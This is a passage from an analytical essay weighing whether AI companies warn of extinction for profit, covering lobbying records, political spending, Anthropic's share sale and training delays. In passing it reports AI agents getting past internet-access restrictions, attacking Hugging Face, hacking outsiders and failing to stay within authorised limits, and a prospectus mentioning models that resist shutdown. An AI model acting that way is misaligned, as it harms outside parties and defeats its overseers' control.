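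The comparison between Amodei and NV Energy is loose, even as a comparison about rules. NV Energy was defending an existing monopoly over customers, whereas Amodei proposed safety standards and limits on the pace of progress that would bind his own company. The editors' other claims are mostly predictions about rules they do not describe.

| Claim | Support in the editorial | Left open |
|---|---|---|
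| Government controls would keep today's leading companies on top almost permanently | An assumption that the industry would approve the controls | Which controls, and whether they would exempt small firms |
| Rules could protect companies from liability and calm opposition to data centres | None | Whether anyone has proposed such protection |
| Officials probably don't understand AI models well | None | Whether the answer is fewer rules or better officials |
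| Slowing American innovation won't hinder China | None | Whether China relies on American models, or would join an agreement |

Two facts in the editorial don't fit its explanation well. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, so rules that favour large companies would no longer protect his job. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS News Hour that the warning attracted so much attention because Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". Leaving may have given him other motives, such as a desire for publicity, but the editors suggest none. They also mention that Altman had delayed OpenAI's public share sale because of safety issues. A delay might reassure investors, but it also postpones raising a great deal of money, and the editors don't explain why a company acting for commercial reasons would want that.

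The editorial's largest gap is that the editors call the concerns real but never ask how serious they are. They quote Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent but omit his next remark, reported by The Washington Times (2026), that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is awkward for a senior employee to admit, and outside researchers can at least ask the company what its plan is. The editors also do not dispute Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet. A reader who put the risk at 20 percent before reading the editorial has no reason to change her estimate, although she might reasonably read the next bill the companies support more closely.

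The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar complaint and asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives when he calls for aggressive regulation. That is about the right amount of doubt, and the article applies it to a proposed regulation.

### When sceptics have money at stake

Jensen Huang's company would sell fewer chips if the AI industry slowed down, and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen invest in start-ups that new rules might burden. People alarmed about AI sometimes treat these financial interests as a refutation of what such men say. They make the same mistake as people who dismiss warnings about AI by pointing to the motives of those who give them.

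Suppose Huang would call the fears "made up" 98 percent of the time if the risk were slight and 90 percent of the time if it were serious. Hearing him say so should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 20 percent to about 19 percent. The disinterested expert in the earlier table warns about 80 percent of serious dangers and 20 percent of slight ones, so hearing that expert say there was nothing to worry about would lower the estimate to about 6 percent. Huang's reassurance is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is slight, but his income from chips is no evidence that AI will kill anyone.

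The sceptics' arguments don't depend on anyone's word. LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors would be just as flawed if he had never worked for a technology company, and Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems is sound regardless of who employs him.

It may be impossible to find an expert with no stake in the question. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a listener should do if every expert may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. Interests can also affect a whole field. Goldman warns that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. This worry applies to AI safety research, which donors fund because they think AI is dangerous, as well as to academics who have built a reputation on doubting the danger.

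When everyone has an interest, the most useful statements are often those that go against the speaker's own. Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong is more informative than another defence of it would be. METR exists to look for danger, so it was also informative when its own tester thought Anthropic's models were too incompetent to do meaningful damage.

### Why motives matter more for a rule than for a risk

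A misaligned superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether or not Anthropic made money from warning about it. The effects of a law, however, depend on how people draft and enforce it, and a company with a stake in the law may influence many of their choices.

Suppose Congress decides to license AI models above a certain level of computing power. A large company might want a low threshold that also covers its smaller rivals, or a test that its own models already pass. The danger could be real whichever version of the bill passes, so legislators can't choose between versions just by proving that the danger is real. They will be tempted to ask the companies, which understand the details best but whose preferences will partly reflect their profits.

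Fortune (2026) pointed out a mild case of this in Amodei's January 2026 essay. He repeatedly presented the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as an important protection against several risks. The constitution also distinguishes Claude from competitors' products. Fortune did not accuse him of insincerity, and he may be right about its value. But if a government made such a document compulsory, Anthropic would already have one.

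Companies also tend to give regulators less evidence that others can check. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 possible American rules and official requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses cited fewer than half as many sources as comments of the same length from universities or civil society groups. An official who relies on businesses' comments is therefore taking more of the content on trust.

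Even here, a motive does not settle the matter. Tran and colleagues repeat the scholar Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule is not a product of regulatory capture just because it matches one group's wishes. Seat belts, for example, made money for their manufacturers. Legislators can compare what a rule would cost, whom it would exempt and how much danger it would remove, all of which matter more than whether Anthropic likes it.

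*Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme*, another of Walton's papers, pairs each common pattern of argument with critical questions that can defeat it. For a motive argument about AI, whichever side makes it, these would be a good start:

1. Does the argument conclude that the claim is false, or only that the speaker's word is worth less?
2. Can anyone check the claim without trusting the speaker, and has anyone done so?
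3. How likely would the speaker be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false?
4. What did the listener believe beforehand, and did that belief come from the same people?
5. Do people with different interests agree, and would they have noticed a mistake?
6. Would the same reasoning discredit the person making the argument?
7. Is the dispute about how large the danger is, or about a particular rule?

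## Whether the companies' record fits the motive explanation

AI executives' record can count for or against the claim that they warn of extinction because it is profitable. If money alone explained the warnings, executives would have begun giving them once they had something to sell, and would stop whenever the warnings cost more than they earned. Executives who sincerely believed the warnings would have started earlier and made some expensive decisions. An executive can also have both motives.

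| | Money alone | Belief alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings begin | After the speaker has something to sell | As soon as he is convinced | Early, but louder when they help the business |
| Who else gives them | Mostly people who profit | People with nothing to gain, and some who lose by it | The same people |
| Which laws the company backs | Those that hurt rivals more | Those that reduce the danger most | Strict ones, as long as it can live with them |
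| What the company gives up | Nothing, once it has counted all the benefits | As much as the danger requires | Something, but not its place in the race |

A mixture of motives, the explanation in the last column, is hard to test because almost any record could fit it. It does lead to one testable prediction, that a company should make smaller sacrifices as its rivals catch up.

### Before there was anything to sell

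In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

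None of these men had an AI product to sell, so today's companies did not invent the idea. The companies could still be using an old idea as advertising, and their executives' early statements are better evidence of whether they are.

Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten collects several examples of AI company founders discussing the danger of AI before they founded their companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Dario Amodei took part in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. In 2014 Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and he later gave $10 million to research on AI safety. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

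Suppose a reader is 70 percent sure that an executive is faking his fear. Suppose also that half of the executives who sincerely hold this fear voiced it before they had a company, but only 5 percent of those who fake it did. If the reader finds that this executive voiced the fear before he had a company, her estimate should fall from 70 percent to about 19 percent. These figures are illustrative, but a large drop is reasonable because few people prepare a sales pitch years before they have a product.

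But the early statements were not entirely disinterested. Musk had already invested in DeepMind, although he later said he did so mainly to keep an eye on the technology. Altman's post asked governments for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of the year he had his own laboratory, which could benefit from such regulation if it counted as one of the good guys. In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated a rival company, xAI.

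One account from inside OpenAI shows both motives. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that the AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking "How do we win?" This is one man's recollection of a quarrel, but the meeting was private, so a warning there could not have impressed customers.

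### People who lose money by warning

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the danger, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, took up the same cause that year. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked for Google for a decade. After leaving, Hinton no longer had a job there to protect.

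Others gave up money or risked losing it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI withdrew the condition after public criticism. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic ten weeks before its shares went on sale and probably gave up millions. Robert O'Callahan quit Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly.

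*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the partisan American newsletter Malone News, points out that The Wall Street Journal published its story about Coxon eighteen minutes before he posted his resignation. He had evidently planned the publicity with a reporter. This does not show that Anthropic planned it with him, and Anthropic had little reason to want an employee to accuse it of "gambling with our lives" just before a share sale.

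These departures are strong evidence that some of the staff are sincere, but the motive argument is mainly about executives, who stayed. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes an argument that does apply to executives. He reports that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through social pressure, and reasons that a company using extinction as marketing would encourage them to discuss it. But companies like to control their advertising, so they might silence staff even about a message they were promoting. Evan Hubinger has also kept his job at Anthropic after speaking more bluntly than Amodei does.

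Amodei's answers fit poorly with the claim that AI companies talk about extinction to market their products. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) recounts that the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If he were using the danger to sell his product, he would very likely have said yes.

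Anthropic was also defensive about its own accidents. It wrote to Congress that the cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. So Anthropic has been frank about the general danger of AI but has played down particular failures that could lead to lawsuits. Belief in the danger doesn't by itself explain why it played down those failures, and neither does a wish to make the product look frighteningly powerful.

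A reputation for taking the danger seriously does help a company attract staff, a commercial benefit that the critics rarely mention. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this advantage is worth a great deal of money. It depends on the recruits' concern being sincere, and they might leave if they came to think their employer's was not.

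### Laws and political money

If the companies wanted strict laws to keep out competitors, they would likely have campaigned for them. The two companies whose warnings attract the most suspicion have a mixed record of doing so.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2022 to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category; agreed in 2025 to the code of practice | Agreed in 2025 to the code of practice |
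| California's SB 1047 (2024), safety duties for the most expensive models | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| California's SB 53 (2025), published safety plans and incident reports | Asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead | Endorsed it |
| Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws | Asked for it in 2025 | Opposed the 2025 attempt; circulated a bill with some pre-emption in 2026 |

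California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence that it would not support every strict law. It is weaker evidence against Andrew Ng's suspicion that large companies want laws to hold back small rivals, because SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would not have applied to most start-ups, so a company hoping to burden them had no reason to support it.

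Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts against Ng's version of the motive explanation, since the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But the law required little change from Anthropic, which already published the kind of documents it requires. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic then wrote a second, weaker framework to satisfy the law, with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally.

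OpenAI's response to SB 53 is a clear example of what Yew and Judge describe, in which a company uses its existing safety commitments to argue against a new law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an interview study of American AI policy by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, also suggests that such resistance to regulation is the more common worry. The researchers asked 17 experts what regulatory capture in this field would look like. The experts were mainly concerned about missing or weak rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. They named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss at all, in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Seventeen opinions cannot measure how much influence the companies have, but they do show that people who study capture closely are not mostly worried about rules that are too strict.

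Large companies have supported regulation for commercial reasons before. According to Malone News, Chicago's large meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to them, and they later ensured that taxpayers kept paying for it. The technology industry, by contrast, has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

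The same paper proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers, who would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered a similar bargain. A company acting from self-interest would be easiest to recognise here, because protection from lawsuits could be worth far more than certification costs. Amodei has publicly rejected such an exchange. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law.

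Anthropic's private proposals were less favourable to regulation. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with some congressional offices. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode thought it would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill is in effect asking for what is in it. Amodei called for states to go further six weeks after the leak, so he may have changed the company's position in response to criticism. Even so, a company's draft bill is better evidence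 of what it will settle for than an essay by its chief executive.

Political spending is also hard to dismiss as talk, and the companies and people close to them have funded opposite sides. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want such laws.

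Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Even so, companies with a joint plan to obtain their own regulation would not spend so much fighting one another. His funding also makes OpenAI's later statements harder to interpret. On 9 September 2026 its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills, while Brockman, its president, was one of the largest donors to a campaign against rules of that kind.

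Safety rules could still help OpenAI and Anthropic compete against freely downloadable models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of the executives' views are "very genuinely held", but also that cheaper models threaten their businesses. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that freely downloadable models are now only about four months behind the best closed American ones. A safety law that made such models hard to release would help the two companies much more than one that inconvenienced start-ups. Legislators should check for that effect in any bill the companies support.

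### Pauses and a dropped promise

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

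These decisions cost money, but a company that cared only about money might have made them too. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or a ban.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is a better test because no incident prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a six-week delay would take away half the lead of a company three months ahead. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that the real loss is smaller because Anthropic's smaller research projects will continue and make up some of the time.

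The delay also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. If executives had been talking about danger mainly to raise money, they had less reason to continue after raising it, though they still had some, since Amodei and his co-founders kept about 10 percent of the company.

Other parts of Anthropic's record point the opposite way. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its models became more powerful than it could keep safe, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said such commitments made no sense for one company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which quotes him, notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but does not claim that one change caused the other.

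Kaplan's reason is the race argument, which a sincere person can accept. But his explanation is also what we would expect from mixed motives, since Anthropic dropped the sacrifice when rivals made it expensive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company also kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

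When Calvin listed conduct of this kind, Amodei answered with a list of expensive choices, including delaying an earlier Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei said a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of them. He has a point, because a critic who treats every sacrifice as publicity has made his theory impossible to refute. But a company could refuse Chinese customers or quarrel with the Pentagon over the military use of its models without believing that AI might kill everyone.

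Soares thinks the sacrifices are much too small given the beliefs. He argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because they cannot stop others from building it has a duty to do everything they can to change that situation. By this standard, six weeks is very little. Amodei could reply that he thinks the danger is manageable, and he has promised to stop if he ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely. The size of his sacrifices therefore depends on both how large he privately thinks the risk is and how much he cares about it.

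Sincerity and commercial aggression can also support each other. Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. If its executives believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, they will see nearly anything that helps Anthropic as a safety measure.

### The prospectus and the share price

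Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the document's 335 pages, 93 are about risks, and Anthropic warns in one passage that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also mentions models that resist shutdown, and new models that arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton business school, who considers this "not an ordinary technology risk".

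The website The State of AI argued in September that talk of extinction had few consequences for Anthropic until it had to put its views in a document its directors would sign. American securities law does add legal risk to such a document, but mostly for leaving dangers out. If a prospectus omits an important risk and the shares later fall, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may be liable too. Courts are also more likely to dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if the company clearly warned of what might go wrong.

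Suppose leaving out a sentence about catastrophe carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion judgment after some serious but survivable accident. Including it would be worth $10 million and cost almost nothing. Once Hubinger had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, any competent lawyer would have insisted on a warning, whether the directors feared extinction or thought it was nonsense. The warning is therefore very weak evidence of what they believe, though it does make it harder for Anthropic to claim later that it was unaware of the risk.

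Investors remained keen to buy Anthropic's shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each in the offering on 18 November, opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offering price. They rose by about 9 percent on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay and called for tougher laws, according to a CNBC figure cited in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

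The warnings did not necessarily raise the price, because many things move a share price, especially in its first fortnight. Some buyers did not want to miss a rare opportunity, and one research firm expected index-tracking funds to buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). On 30 November investors may have hoped that new laws would protect Anthropic from competitors, or felt relieved that the delay was only six weeks. Testing whether warnings raise share prices would mean comparing Anthropic's shares with similar ones after many such announcements.

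Investors' estimates before the sale do not clearly support the hype story either. In early October, after a month of warnings, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that they lowered this to about $1.4 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell in November. The briefing and the wider market explain these changes without reference to the warnings.

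A high share price also doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. An investor choosing between $100 in cash and $100 worth of Anthropic shares has no reason to prefer the cash because of extinction, since both would be worthless if everyone died. Nobody could profit from a correct bet on extinction either. Share prices can reflect fears of lawsuits, accidents and bans, but they barely reflect the risk of extinction.

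### Alexander's verdict

Alexander concludes from the early statements and the outside experts that the explanations based on hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false". He is right about the crudest of them. The companies could not have invented a fear that Turing, Wiener and Good expressed decades before those companies existed, and executives are unlikely to have made up for profit a warning they were already giving years earlier. A purely commercial explanation is even harder to believe when people gave up shares to repeat the warning.

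Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, relying on Katja Grace's survey, most of whose respondents were academics. The survey shows that many outsiders are worried, but he gives no separate figure for company researchers to compare them with. The early warnings were also not fully independent. Musk and Altman both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Amodei was debating Yudkowsky, so their agreement partly reflects shared arguments.

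He also argues that such a corporate plot would be incredibly stupid, since it means telling the public that your product may kill them. Companies do sometimes adopt stupid plans. More importantly, most of the surviving versions of the motive explanation do not require a plan, including Michael Serazio's about advertising and Garry Tan's about unintended help for large companies. Evidence that Amodei was sincere in 2013 does not count against either of these.

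Even if Amodei has held his belief for thirteen years, that doesn't explain why he publicised it when he did. He may have chosen a time when elections and a share sale made that useful, as some of the experts in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suspect. The summer's incidents and the faster research inside Anthropic could also explain the timing, and they fit the dates at least as well. Regulatory capture also remains a danger, as Anthropic's leaked bill suggests.

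Even if Alexander had refuted every version of the motive explanation, he would have shown only that the executives mean what they say. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October. They were wrong, but they would have passed every test of sincerity in this record, since they had held the belief for years, had nothing to sell and suffered heavy losses by acting on it.
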